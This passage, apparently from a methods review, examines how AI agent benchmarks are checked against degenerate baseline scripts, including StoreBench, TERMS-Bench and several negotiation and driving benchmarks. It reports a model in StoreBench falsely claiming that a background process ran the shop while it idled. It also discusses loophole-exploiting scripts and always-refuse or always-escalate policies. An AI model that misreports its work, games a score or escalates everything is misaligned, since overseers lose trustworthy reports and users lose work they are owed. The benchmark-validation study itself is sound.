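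A much smaller check is still useful for large collections. In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 520 generators of visual puzzles for training models. For each sampled puzzle, they checked that it had rendered properly, that it had a question and an answer, and that the grader accepted the correct answer and rejected one fixed wrong answer. On these checks, 502 generators earned the top grade, and the team rewrote the other 18. The wrong-answer check catches a grader that accepts everything, but it would miss a generator whose answer is usually "3", because it doesn't measure how often a single answer is right. A separate diversity score does take the spread of answers into account.

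### How many runs the checks need

Suppose a degenerate strategy succeeds in 40% of episodes and the heuristic in 55%. If each policy plays *n* independent episodes, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / *n*] = √(0.4875 / *n*)

For the gap of 0.15 to equal two standard errors, *n* must be 4 × 0.4875 / 0.15², or about 87 episodes for each policy.

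Even then, sound environments fail the check too often. If the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the observed gap falls short of that about half the time. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses the conventional 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This standard replaces the 4 in the formula with (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85, and raises the requirement to about 170 episodes each.

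The episodes also have to be different cases. A deterministic script in a deterministic environment gets the same result every time it runs the same case, so 87 runs of one ticket provide no more information than one run. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* makes a related distinction for games, between variation across random seeds and variation across opponents. In its formula, more seeds against the same opponents reduce only the seed part.

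The designer can often save runs by giving both policies the same cases and the same random seeds, then averaging the differences. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the saving. The variance of the estimated gap falls by 2/*n* times the covariance of the two policies' scores, so pairing helps when both tend to do well on the same seeds. For success rates of 0.40 and 0.55, the formula gives these numbers:

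| Design | Runs per policy for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|
| Independent episodes | 87 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 44 |
| Paired, correlation 0.74 | 23 |
| Paired, correlation −0.3 | 113 |

A correlation of 0.74 is the highest possible for these rates. It means the heuristic succeeds on every case where the degenerate strategy does.

Sharma compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in an economic simulator with 100 households. Across 22 seeds, the correlations between results with and without the basic income ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. With one training objective, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired analysis gave a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052, while an analysis that treated the runs as independent couldn't rule out an increase. Each seed in this simulator also fixes how the policies learn, which probably makes the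 correlations higher than a benchmark designer should expect.

Pairing can make the estimate slightly less precise when one of the policies is constant. A policy that always escalates succeeds on exactly one kind of ticket. If the heuristic does worse on that kind than on the others, as in the example above, the two scores are negatively correlated, which is what reduces the precision. Fixing the number of tickets of each kind removes the problem, because the constant policy's score then doesn't vary.

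A pass mark also has to allow for variation in the models' behaviour. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness, one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. On 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about 5.7 points. If the pass mark were three points above a degenerate strategy's score, a single pass would then be very weak evidence that an agent is better than that strategy.

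### StoreBench's scripts and gates

In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) apply nearly all of this procedure to a simulated online clothes shop. The agent runs the shop for 30 to 45 days in most tasks. Customers place orders around the clock, suppliers change prices or fail, and some shocks come with no warning. The agent has 29 tools, and each call except a status check uses one operation. It gets between 11 and 20 operations per half-day window and can't save unused ones, so reading a report leaves fewer operations for shipping orders. The main suite has 11 tasks, each with three random seeds, for a total of 33 cells.

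The score has three parts. Growth in net assets counts for 0.7, reliability in shipping orders and handling returns for 0.2, and attendance for 0.1. Before testing models, the team ran six scripts through the same tools and budgets:

| Script | What it does | Mean score | Cells passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-triage | Runs the shop by sensible rules of thumb | 0.764 | 97% |
| Rule-based | Works through a clerk's checklist | 0.638 | 12% |
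| Blast-list | Ships everything and decides nothing | 0.463 | 0% |
| Absentee | Attends every window but never acts | 0.100 | 0% |
| Exploiter | Tries every loophole that the team has closed | 0.039 | 0% |
| Do-nothing | Takes no part | 0.000 | 0% |

Raghuvanshi and colleagues call these scripts anchors, because they fix the scale for each cell. Absentee's growth marks the zero for business, and the pass mark lies halfway between the two best honest scripts that trade. Each cell has to meet four conditions, which the team calls gates:

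- Smart-triage and rule-based both outscore blast-list and the scripts that don't trade.
- The better of the two also beats blast-list by a minimum gap. Otherwise the task rewards activity instead of judgement.
- The pass mark clears the script on either side by a margin for noise. If the top two scripts tie, it goes just below both.
- The exploiter scores below "every honest anchor".

One proposed task, skeleton-crew, failed the second condition because mass shipping earned more than triage under its original budget of operations. The team changed and recalibrated the task instead of accepting a smaller gap. No task of that name appears in the final suite. Blast-list is the most useful script here, because without it a designer would have compared the heuristic only with scripts that score 0.10 or less and seen no problem.

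Three seeds per task is far fewer than 87 episodes, but these scores are continuous and the scripts' results vary little. On the steady task, smart-triage beats blast-list by 0.28, 0.26 and 0.32 on the three seeds. The mean gap is about 16 standard errors, though three values give only a rough estimate of the error. Smart-triage's lead over rule-based is much less certain in some tasks. On perfect-storm, which combines several shocks, the differences are −0.07, 0.10 and 0.04, so the mean is half a standard error from zero. The first condition allows for this by not requiring either of those two scripts to outscore the other.

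The team also checked whether a search using little compute could find a high score. On one cell, where the pass mark was 0.72, the best of 300 episodes scored 0.21 with random search and 0.40 with hill climbing. Neither search found blast-list, a mindless script that the designers already had and that scores 0.49 on the same cell, so these results are weak evidence of what a better search would find.

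Reinforcement learning is a stronger search for loopholes. After 1,080 training episodes on five other tasks, Qwen3.5-27B raised its mean score on the main suite from 0.136 to 0.373, still below blast-list's score. It improved mainly by shipping and handling returns more reliably. This is only mild evidence that no easy loophole remains, because it comes from one training run of a fairly small model.

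### What the pass rates and scores mean

Smart-triage's 97% pass rate is weak evidence that the tasks are fair to a competent operator, because it follows almost entirely from where the team put the pass mark. If the mark lies between the scores of the two best scripts, the best one passes and the runner-up fails. In the published scores, smart-triage is the best script or ties for the lead in 31 of the 33 cells. In one more, rule-based leads by 0.01 but both scripts score above the mark, so smart-triage passes 32 cells, or 97%. Its one failure is a perfect-storm cell, where rule-based scores 0.77 and smart-triage 0.70. Rule-based passes that cell and three others where the two scripts nearly tie and both score above the mark, which makes 4 of 33, or 12%. Blast-list's 0% also follows from the placement of the mark, since blast-list is never among the top two.

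The scores provide information that the pass rates don't. Smart-triage beat blast-list by 0.30 on average, and the way the team set the pass mark did not force a gap of that size, although the second condition did require some gap.

Setting the pass mark halfway between two scripts' scores also makes some tasks much easier to pass. On cold-start, where the agent has to rebuild the shop, the checklist scores only 0.13, so the pass mark is about 0.44, compared with at least 0.69 on every other task. All seven models average above the cold-start mark. Muse Spark 1.2, the weakest, passes about eight of its 99 trials. It averages 0.69 on the nine cold-start trials and at most 0.55 on any other task, so most of its passes probably come from cold-start.

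In some cells the mark is very close to both scripts' scores. In one cell of black-swan, a task with a silent crash in demand, the scripts score 0.75 and 0.77 and the mark is 0.76. This margin is enough to separate the scripts, because StoreBench produces the same run whenever the actions are the same. But a model whose score varies by more than 0.01 between attempts could pass or fail there by luck.

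In the fourth condition, "every honest anchor" must exclude do-nothing. Raghuvanshi and colleagues report that every cell meets all four conditions, but the exploiter averages 0.039 and do-nothing scores 0 in every cell, so the exploiter beats do-nothing in at least one. The phrase may cover absentee, which earns 0.10 for attendance alone, or only the three scripts that trade. The difference matters little for these results, but a designer who copies the rule should name the scripts. Either way, the exploiter tries only loopholes that the team has already found and fixed.

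A larger puzzle is that the highest script score in each of the 33 cells is between 0.74 and 0.78, which seems too low under the printed formula. The formula sets the business part to 0 for absentee's growth and 1 for the best script's growth, so the best script in a cell should earn the full 0.7, plus 0.1 if it attends every window, for a total of at least 0.80.

One explanation that fits well is that the scale for business is actually 1.5 times as long as in the printed formula. The best script would then earn two thirds of the available business credit and, with perfect reliability and attendance, score 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or 0.767. This is a guess, because Raghuvanshi and colleagues publish the separate parts of the score for models but not for scripts. The ranking and pass rates are the same either way, because the same formula applies to models and scripts, but the length of the scale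 changes what a model's score means. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averages 0.614 for business, which means it made about 61% of the best script's gain over absentee under the printed formula, or about 92% on the longer scale.

### Models, people and a full year

No model matched smart-triage's average on the main suite.

| | Mean score | Trials or cells passed |
|---|---|---|
| Smart-triage | 0.764 | 97% |
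| Human experts | 0.708 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.700 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 36% |
| Rule-based | 0.638 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 19% |
| Blast-list | 0.463 | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.387 | 8% |

Muse Spark 1.2 scored 0.387, which is lower than the score of a script that ships everything. Without the scripts for comparison, that score might look like a weak but real attempt. In 26% of all model trials, the shop ran short of stock because the agent bought too little or too late, and in 60 trials the agent never ordered any stock.

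The human result depends on which attempts count. Eleven people with reported e-commerce experience supplied, between them, one result for each of the 33 cells, while each model's figure averages three attempts per cell. In three cells the team replaced an earlier completed attempt, twice with a retry after coaching and once with a different person's attempt after a platform fault. With the earliest completed attempts, the human mean is 0.656, below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The team also gave later cells more often to participants who had done well, and the written briefing included rules of thumb similar to smart-triage's. The figures suggest that experienced people and the best models do about equally well through this interface, but they don't establish that people do better.

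The comparison with the script reverses on the year-long task, which has one window a day, twelve operations per window and no scripted shocks. The smart-triage script scores about 0.76. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all score between 0.966 and 0.976, Muse Spark 1.2 scores 0.862 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.783. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash scores below the script, at 0.496. In four of its nine attempts, it claimed that a background process was running the shop and just waited. In the five attempts where it did the work, it averaged 0.799, which is above the script's score.

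The models did the year-long run under Claude Code, a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) that summarises old context when it grows too long. They ran the main suite under a different harness, goose, which never summarised context during an episode. The year-long run also differs in length and has no shocks, and Raghuvanshi and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of the harness. Running the 11 short tasks under Claude Code would isolate it. Until then, the result that no model matches the heuristic has been shown only for models under goose.

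The year-long cells met the same four conditions as the others, yet the four leading models scored within 0.01 of each other. A heuristic baseline shows that a task is beyond simple scripts, but not whether it is hard enough to separate strong agents.

### Scripts for always doubting and always being vague

In Weston and colleagues' benchmark, an agent measures a material's thermal properties with a simulator that may be wrong. The simulator can fail because its calculation grid is too coarse, which the agent can fix, or because it leaves out some physics, such as heat leaking from the sides. In the control tasks, it has neither problem. The obvious degenerate strategies all involve doubting the simulator.

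Before running any model, the team compared scripts on a development set. In the first group of tasks, the reference has access to the ground truth and scores 0.009 on the measured properties, where lower is better. A careful heuristic scores 0.018, and a naive script that fits the simulator to all the data scores 1.54. The gap between the heuristic and the naive script is too large for noise to be much of a concern.

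Two constant policies test the labels that agents attach to their findings. One always rejects the simulator, and its accuracy on the control tasks was 0, below the required limit of 0.2. The other always attributes the problem to the numerical calculation. It was right on every task with a coarse grid and wrong on every task with missing physics. That diagnosis is correct when the grid is coarse, but a benchmark with only coarse-grid tasks would have rewarded an agent for giving it every time.

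One secondary measure, whether a policy correctly judges if the simulator is adequate, is less reliable. The naive script is right 74.5% of the time, probably because the simulator's physics is adequate in about that share of the tasks. The reference and the heuristic are right every time, so the naive script still ranks below them, but a model could score 75% on this measure without showing any judgement.

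The team also wrote scripts for more specific shortcuts. In tasks with both a coarse grid and missing physics, one script fixes the grid and then treats the simulator as correct. It scores 1.884 (lower is better), and its ranges never contain the true value. A "humble" script that also estimates the simulator's error scores 0.904, but its ranges contain the true value only 47% of the time. The check still passes because it requires only that the humble script score better than the shortcut. This shows that the shortcut fails, but not that a simple competent method succeeds. The evidence that competent methods can succeed comes from the best models. On the final test's version of these tasks, the ranges given by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 contained the true value at least 99% of the time.

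An agent can also avoid being wrong by always giving a vague answer. The *interval score* penalizes this by adding the width of the range to 40 times the distance of any miss, both measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale. For a true conductivity of 0.70, the penalty for the range 0.35–1.40 is therefore 24 times the penalty for 0.68–0.72.

The factor of 40 comes from the 95% ranges that the task asks for. Suppose an agent raises the top of its range by a tiny amount *d*. The extra width adds *d* to its score, where lower is better, but if the truth is above the range, the change also subtracts 40*d*. Raising the top therefore helps only if the agent thinks the truth has more than a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of being higher. The same holds at the bottom, so the agent does best by reporting the 95% range it actually believes, with 2.5% on each side. Weston and colleagues found that telling three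 Claude models to widen their ranges to allow for the simulator's errors didn't detectably improve their scores, because their estimates were too far off for modest widening to help. On one task with a true value of 0.70, Claude Opus 5.5 reported 0.80–1.75, a wide range that still missed the true value, and scored 2.66.

The published checks don't include a script that always gives the widest plausible range. Conductivities in the benchmark run from 0.3 to 15, so a script that always answers "0.3 to 15" would score log₁₀(50), or 1.70, without measuring anything. That is worse than the naive script's 1.54 but better than two of the nine models scored on tasks with missing physics (1.76 for Muse Glimmer 30B and 2.07 for Gemma 4 31B). The comparison is loose because the models' scores also cover two other properties. Still, this score would be a useful baseline on the leaderboard, since a model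 that scores above it has done worse than someone who knows only which materials are in the test.

### A reference that must pass and baselines that must fail

In *Autonomous Science Bench*, Wen and Liu (2026) deliberately set a pass mark that a reference meets and simple scripts don't. In each of six tasks, an agent orders batches of experiments under a budget, receives results drawn mostly from published laboratory data, and then delivers a model that predicts the results of experiments it was not allowed to run. To pass, it must both find enough good designs and rank unseen ones well. A do-nothing agent must score 0 and the reference must score 1.

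The calibration has four rules. The reference must pass with at least a 10% margin on the released data. Scripts that ignore their results must fail at least 90% of repeated trials. In most tasks, these trials redraw which designs the agent can order and which it must predict. The search part of the test must not require finding more than half of the available good designs. The prediction part must contain enough good designs to rank.

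Requiring a pass on both search and prediction blocks scripts that are good at only one. In a task to design a protein sensor for lead, one script ignores all results and orders the variants with the most of the studied changes. It finds 10% more good variants than the search part requires, but reaches only 70% of the score required for prediction. Across 30 redraws, it passed both parts twice, which is within the limit of three passes.

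Wen and Liu broke one of their own rules in the coercivity task and documented it. In this task, agents look for magnetic alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel that resist demagnetisation. The good alloys form two separate groups, and the published literature points to only one of them. A script that orders the 64 alloys nearest to an equal mix of cobalt and nickel, without any learning, finds 39 of the 60 best. Wen and Liu therefore identified the ten best alloys in each group and based half the score on the share found in the worse-covered group and half on the share found of all 20. An agent that finds only one group scores at most 0.25.

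Even so, the best of 66 fixed rules for choosing alloys scored exactly 0.50, which would have passed under the usual limit, so the authors raised the pass mark to 0.60. An agent now needs six of the ten best alloys in each group, or five in one and nine in the other. Raising the mark was right, because the limit of one half exists to keep the task feasible, and the reference still scores 1.54 times the new mark. However, the new mark was only tested against rules the authors thought of, and another rule might still pass.

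A single pass by the reference can also be misleading. In the task on catalysts for producing oxygen from water, the reference breaks ties in its first batch by the materials' order in the catalogue. When Wen and Liu shuffled the catalogue 12 times, the reference passed on only six of the orders, including the released one. The task is solvable, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each passed it in all three attempts. But a single failure on it is weak evidence about an agent's ability, because a sound strategy fails on half the orders.

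The scripts that must fail in that task also had too few repetitions. None passed on any of the 12 orders, but a script with a 20% chance of passing each independent trial would fail all 12 about 7% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a script passes less than 10% of the time takes 29 failures in a row.

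## Negotiation and game environments: always conceding, never conceding

The right action for a help-desk ticket is settled before the agent opens it, but the right move in a negotiation or game depends on another party, whose aims the agent can't see and whose behaviour may change in response. The designer has to supply that party, usually as another script. The obvious degenerate strategies are conceding at once and never conceding.

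### A buyer, two sellers and three strategies

A *reservation price* is the worst price a party would accept. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a buyer and the seller won't take less than $60. Any price between the two leaves both better off, and economists call that range the *zone of possible agreement*. Its width, $40 here, is the surplus the two sides divide. At a price *p*, the buyer's share is (100 − *p*)/40, so a deal at $90 gives the buyer 0.25 and a deal at $70 gives 0.75.

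Let the agent be the buyer and the seller a script, with ten rounds to agree. The seller asks $90 in the first round and $2 less in each later one, and takes any offer that at least matches its current price. Three simple buyers do very differently:

- One accepts the first price and pays $90.
- Another opens at $50 and in each round closes 10% of the remaining distance to $100, offering $55, then $59.50, and so on. In the eighth round it offers $76.09 while the seller is asking $76, and they settle.
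- The third offers $50 every time. The seller is still asking $72 at the end, so there is no deal.

The environment can also include a second seller, who first asks $120 and then lowers the price by $2 each round to a minimum of $110. No price suits both the buyer and this seller, so the buyer should leave without a deal.

| Buyer's strategy | Deal with first seller | Surplus share | Deal with second seller | Profit from second seller |
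|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Yes | 0.25 | Yes | −$20 |
| Concede 10% a round | Yes | 0.60 | No | $0 |
| Never move from $50 | No | 0 | No | $0 |

If the test has equal numbers of both sellers and scores buyers by deals closed, the buyer who always accepts comes first with 100%, the conceder closes 50%, and the stubborn buyer closes none. If it scores them by money, the conceder earns about $12 per negotiation and the buyer who always accepts loses $5. The test needs both sellers because the buyer who always accepts closes every deal with the first at a small profit, while a buyer who never moves handles the second perfectly.

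### TERMS-Bench

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark along these lines, TERMS-Bench, which they describe in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. The agent bargains over one price for up to ten rounds, as either buyer or seller. It knows its own reservation price and the public limits on offers. The simulated counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden.

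The counterpart never accepts a price beyond its own limit. It is more likely to accept a price within that limit if the price is good, it is in a hurry or the deadline is close. If it does not accept, it makes a counter-offer that moves a fraction of the way from its last price towards its limit, plus a little noise. From the halfway point of the negotiation, it may also walk away from an offer beyond its limit. A language model turns each decision into a natural message but does not affect prices or outcomes.

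Each agent plays the same 1,800 episodes. In 1,200 of them a deal is feasible, and in the other 600 the seller's limit is above the buyer's. The main score is the agent's average share of the surplus in feasible episodes, with a failure to reach a deal counted as zero. It equals the deal rate multiplied by the average share per deal. For infeasible episodes, the benchmark reports the *false-agreement rate*, the percentage in which the agent made a deal.

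Three scripts serve as baselines. With each offer they concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own reservation price.

| Agent | Surplus share | Deal rate when feasible | Share per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 0.699 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | 0.721 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 98.2% | 0.672 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 0.640 | 99.8% | 0.641 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.639 | 99.7% | 0.641 |
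| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.618 | 97.5% | 0.633 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.611 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.604 | 98.2% | 0.614 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.606 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.597 | 97.1% | 0.614 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 99.4% | 0.535 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 0.523 |
| *Concede 30%* | 0.387 | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| *Concede 10%* | 0.290 | 94.5% | 0.307 |
| *Concede 1%* | 0.273 | 92.2% | 0.296 |
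| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.363 |

When ranked by deal rate, the script that concedes 30% ties for first place with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and beats Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1, which wins the largest share per deal, ranks below eleven other models and the 30% script. When ranked by surplus, twelve of the thirteen models score well above all three scripts. GPT-4o-mini scores below all three, mainly because it walks away from or fails to close almost half of the feasible deals. In the deals it closes, it gets more than the two scripts that concede more slowly.

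The most stubborn script struck fewer bargains, and they were worse, although stubbornness might be expected to win better terms. This is probably because the scripts accept any offer within their own limit, so a script that hardly moves closes most deals on the counterpart's terms. If so, the 1% conceder is more like a buyer who takes the first tolerable price than one who never gives way.

Zhang and colleagues calculated a reference policy by working backwards from the last round with full knowledge of how the counterpart behaves, but not of its hidden type. The top models reach about 77% of that policy's surplus, and the 30% conceder reaches 43%.

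**Almost no agent made a false agreement in the infeasible episodes.** Twelve models and all three scripts had a false-agreement rate of zero, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one false agreement in 600. The scripts couldn't have made any, because they never go beyond their own reservation price. The published baselines don't include a script that accepts every offer, but its results follow from the rules. In the infeasible episodes, every price the counterpart offers is beyond the agent's limit, so the script would make a false agreement every time. It would also close every feasible deal, for a pooled deal rate of 100%. If the benchmark instead counted a deal as correct only when one was feasible, the script would score 67%, the share of episodes that are feasible.

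A false-agreement rate of zero is weak evidence of judgement, since an agent that never agrees to anything also scores zero. An agent may also avoid a false agreement only because the counterpart walks away or time runs out. TERMS-Bench therefore records how often the agent itself ended an infeasible negotiation, and the models differed considerably on this measure.

The benchmark also lets an agent reach deals without negotiating. If the software can't parse an agent's reply, it accepts the standing offer when that offer is no worse than walking away, and otherwise offers the agent's reservation price. An agent that returned gibberish every round would therefore probably close most of the feasible deals and never make a false agreement. Its deal rate could look respectable, and readers would notice the problem only if they checked the violations column, which counts each unreadable reply.

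### Agreement without payoffs

Some negotiation environments have no prices from which to calculate surplus. In Andric's (2026) *Diversity Without Fidelity*, five agents bargain over a regulation for 15 turns, and an authority decides anything left unresolved. On each turn, one agent chooses to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit, and gives a short reason. A fixed rule then classifies the ending from the last ten turns. The ending counts as a compromise if at least 30% of the moves are concessions and at least two agents make them. It counts as a consensus if at least 80% of the moves are concessions or support, including every move in the final round.

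Scripts played one of the scenarios, 15 runs for each policy. Except in the mixed group, all five agents followed the same one.

| Policy | Runs with agreement |
|---|---|
| Concede more often as time runs out | 14 |
| The same, with 10% random moves | 13 |
| Mixed group without hardliners | 13 |
| Support once others have softened enough | 7 |
| Concede only after someone else does | 0 |
| Always counter (hardliner) | 0 |

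Andric uses these results to show that the environment permits agreement, and they do. But the measure of agreement is in effect a count of conciliatory moves near the end. Under the rule as worded, five agents that conceded on every turn would reach consensus in all 15 runs and outrank every policy in the table. Because there are no payoffs, the score does not distinguish a good settlement from a surrender.

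That matters less for Andric's purpose than it would for a test of negotiating skill. The study tests whether language models can stand in for human negotiators, so the target is a plausible mix of endings, and a model that always compromises fails, as does one that always deadlocks. Without a structured notebook, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 countered on every turn of every run, as the hardliner script does. When the agents used the notebook to keep private notes on concessions and open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement.

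Deadlock could be the sensible choice, because the authority settles everything without penalizing the agents. Andric replies that ordinary conceding strategies reach agreement under the same deadline, so holding out isn't the only reasonable way to play. But without payoffs, we can't tell whether those conceders did better than the hardliners.

A broken run can also look like deadlock, because the software replaces any unreadable or missing reply with "oppose". During one provider outage, every GPT-5.2 turn in a scenario failed, and all those runs would have been classified as ending without agreement, just like genuine deadlocks. Andric found the fault in the record of where each move came from, discarded the batch and ran it again.

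### Right of way

Conceding can also mean letting another driver go first. In *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026), an agent reads descriptions of a traffic scene and decides how to drive. The other road user's intention shows only in its movements. At an intersection, the other car will either drive through or brake; a pedestrian will either cross or only lurch towards the road; and on a merge, a vehicle in the lane may or may not make room.

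The expert is a short set of rules, such as creeping forward to see how the other car reacts, or slowing down to merge behind a vehicle that won't yield. Before accepting a scenario, Kumar requires the expert to succeed at least 70% of the time and to beat every constant policy. These conditions resemble StoreBench's gates, but they don't set a minimum gap between the expert and the constant policies. Kumar dropped several other scenarios, including a four-way stop and a parking lot, because they were easy to game or trivial to grade.

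The table gives success rates followed by collision rates, over 200 episodes for each entry. The remaining episodes ended in neither.

| Policy | Intersection | Pedestrian | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.89 / 0.11 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Cautious | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.64 |
| Always proceed | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.39 | 0.64 / 0.36 |
| Always stop | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.00 / 0.19 | 0.00 / 0.64 |
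| Random | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.36 |

The expert outscores the next-best script by at least 0.33 in every scenario, far more than chance would produce with 200 episodes, so the discrimination test passes.

The policy of always stopping collided in 52% of the intersection episodes and 64% of the merges. Kumar, who designed it, describes it as blocking the intersection and never merging, which suggests a policy that is useless but safe. Perhaps the car comes to rest in the other vehicle's path. A designer who assumed the policy was safe, without measuring it, would have been wrong.

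On the merge, the cautious policy's rates are exactly those of always proceeding, reversed. This suggests that the cautious policy fails in every episode where always proceeding succeeds, and that proceeding is the right choice in about 64% of the merge episodes. If so, balancing the episodes would bring always proceeding down to about 0.50.

Kumar tested six language models released in 2024 and 2025. Their average success rates ran from 0.47 to 0.68, and three scored below the 0.58 for always proceeding. On the merge, all six scored between 0.39 and 0.56, below the 0.64 for always proceeding. At the intersection, DeepSeek V3.2 had a success rate of 0.98. Kumar's leaderboard lists the expert at 1.00 there, ahead of every model, but the table of scripts lists it at 0.89, which would put it behind three of them.

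Success rate alone doesn't show how a policy fails. With the pedestrian, DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in only 17% of episodes, far fewer than a policy of always proceeding. But it ran out of time in 65%, so it hit the pedestrian in at most 18%, compared with 39% for always proceeding.

### When the metric decides the order

In *CoupVisor*, the study of the bluffing game Coup, a strategy of never challenging scored 0.25 higher than the adviser on outcome accuracy, the share of decisions that looked right in hindsight. Its F1 for challenges was zero, but most claims in the simulated games were true, so trusting everyone was usually right. The adviser recommended too many challenges. Among 2,670 challenged claims inspected in the study, it recommended challenging 942 that were true and missed only 96 that were false.

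The study's main finding is about learned players, whose ranking depended on the reward. When players were rewarded for gaining coins, eliminating opponents and matching the moves in recorded games, a policy trained to imitate those moves averaged 1.04 per game. A deep Q-network, which learns the long-run value of each action, averaged −0.29. Under a second reward, the Q-network led with 6.74 and the imitation policy scored 3.38.

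*CoupVisor* goes too far in attributing the reversal to the reward alone. The Q-network was retrained for the second comparison with 1,000 episodes instead of 100, so the extra training may account for some of its gain. The second reward, which the paper describes as aligned with winning, gives a point whenever the policy picks the same move as the eventual winner of a recorded game, so a policy could score well without having to win a game itself.

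The second comparison gives a cleaner case, because the policies and the games are the same. A heuristic that weighs the expected value of each move beats the imitator on reward, 3.68 to 3.38, but the imitator matches the winner's actions more often, 33% to 26%. A designer checking that a heuristic beats a degenerate strategy should therefore use the leaderboard's metric, and preferably one or two others.

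### Beating the script

An agent that beats a scripted counterpart may only have found a weakness in the script. The first seller in the example above always comes down to $72 by the tenth round. A buyer who offers $72 every time therefore gets a surplus share of 0.70, more than the conceder's 0.60, while ignoring everything the seller does. The buyer who never moved from $50 failed only because that offer was too low. To find the highest score a fixed offer can get, the designer has to try every price.

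Varying the counterpart helps. Suppose half the sellers follow the same script but stop at $80. The fixed offer of $72 now fails with them and earns $14 on average. The best fixed offer is $80, which earns $20 from either kind of seller. The conceder settles at $76.09 with one kind and $80.63 with the other, earning $21.64 on average. It beats the best fixed offer by only $1.64, and only because the buyer can't know which kind of seller it has met.

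TERMS-Bench applies the idea with six hidden families of counterpart. Four differ in how strongly the counterpart reacts to the agent's recent offers and whether its messages reveal its stance. The fifth is noisy, and the sixth uses hardball tactics. Zhang and colleagues report that bargaining style varied much less across families for the same model than it did between models. When they replaced the invented prices with the price histories of 831 Amazon products, the ranking of eleven models barely changed (rank correlation 0.90).

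These results make it less likely that the rankings depend on one setting. They are weaker evidence that the rankings would hold with a different kind of counterpart, because all six families and the Amazon version use the same formulas, and the families differ only in their coefficients. One coefficient makes the counterpart concede less to an agent that has recently conceded a lot. It ranges from 0.30 to 2.60, and the fast conceder's surplus must depend partly on the value the designers chose. The rankings also depend on the mix of episodes. In the hardest fifth, where the zone of agreement tends to be narrow and the counterpart aggressive, the correlation with the overall ranking falls to 0.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to fifth.

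A scripted counterpart gives every agent the same opponent and lets researchers calculate the best possible play to use as a reference. If the counterpart is another language model, nobody can calculate that reference, and a good result may reflect a skilful agent or a weak opponent. Zhang and colleagues stress, however, that their reference policy is optimal only for their simulator and that studies with people are still needed.

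Deceptive counterparts are a harder test than noisy ones. Kumar first added random noise to the other car's movements to make the intersection harder, but this had no effect on DeepSeek V3.2, which could average over several turns. Kumar then had the other car mislead the model, for instance by braking as if to yield and then driving on. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.90 to 0.40, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed near 1.00. A strategy of always proceeding ignores the other car's movements, so it should still score about 0.50, which is higher than Qwen's score.

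A policy's results can depend as much on the other agents as on the policy itself, so a score against one set of opponents may not hold against another. In Andric's study, five agents that each waited for someone else to concede never agreed, but groups that mixed such agents with more forthcoming ones agreed in 13 of 15 runs. In *CoupVisor*, the adviser's F1 was 0.564 when most opponents were aggressive and 0.283 when most were honest.

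Scripted opponents with fixed styles also can't punish a predictable player. Human players would start bluffing every turn once they noticed that someone never challenged, but the opponents in the Coup simulator don't adapt this way, as the study acknowledges. A designer could add an opponent that bluffs more often after each unchallenged claim. Never challenging would then score much lower on outcome accuracy, because fewer and fewer of the accepted claims would be true.

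## Escalation and refusal: always handing the decision over

An agent that escalates or refuses everything gets a perfect score if a benchmark counts only harmful actions, so the benchmark also has to count the human time used and the useful work left undone. A negotiation benchmark that scores surplus already penalizes an agent that always concedes, because that agent gets a bad price.

*Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?* (Nguy, 2026) describes a system that accidentally became a constant policy. The system compares an agent's proposed action with written policies and chooses to act, hold (do nothing) or escalate to a reviewer. A search step finds policies that might apply, a classifier labels how each relates to the action, and a fixed rule turns those labels into a decision. On 2,304 synthetic test actions, the search step found every relevant policy, but the system escalated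 every action.

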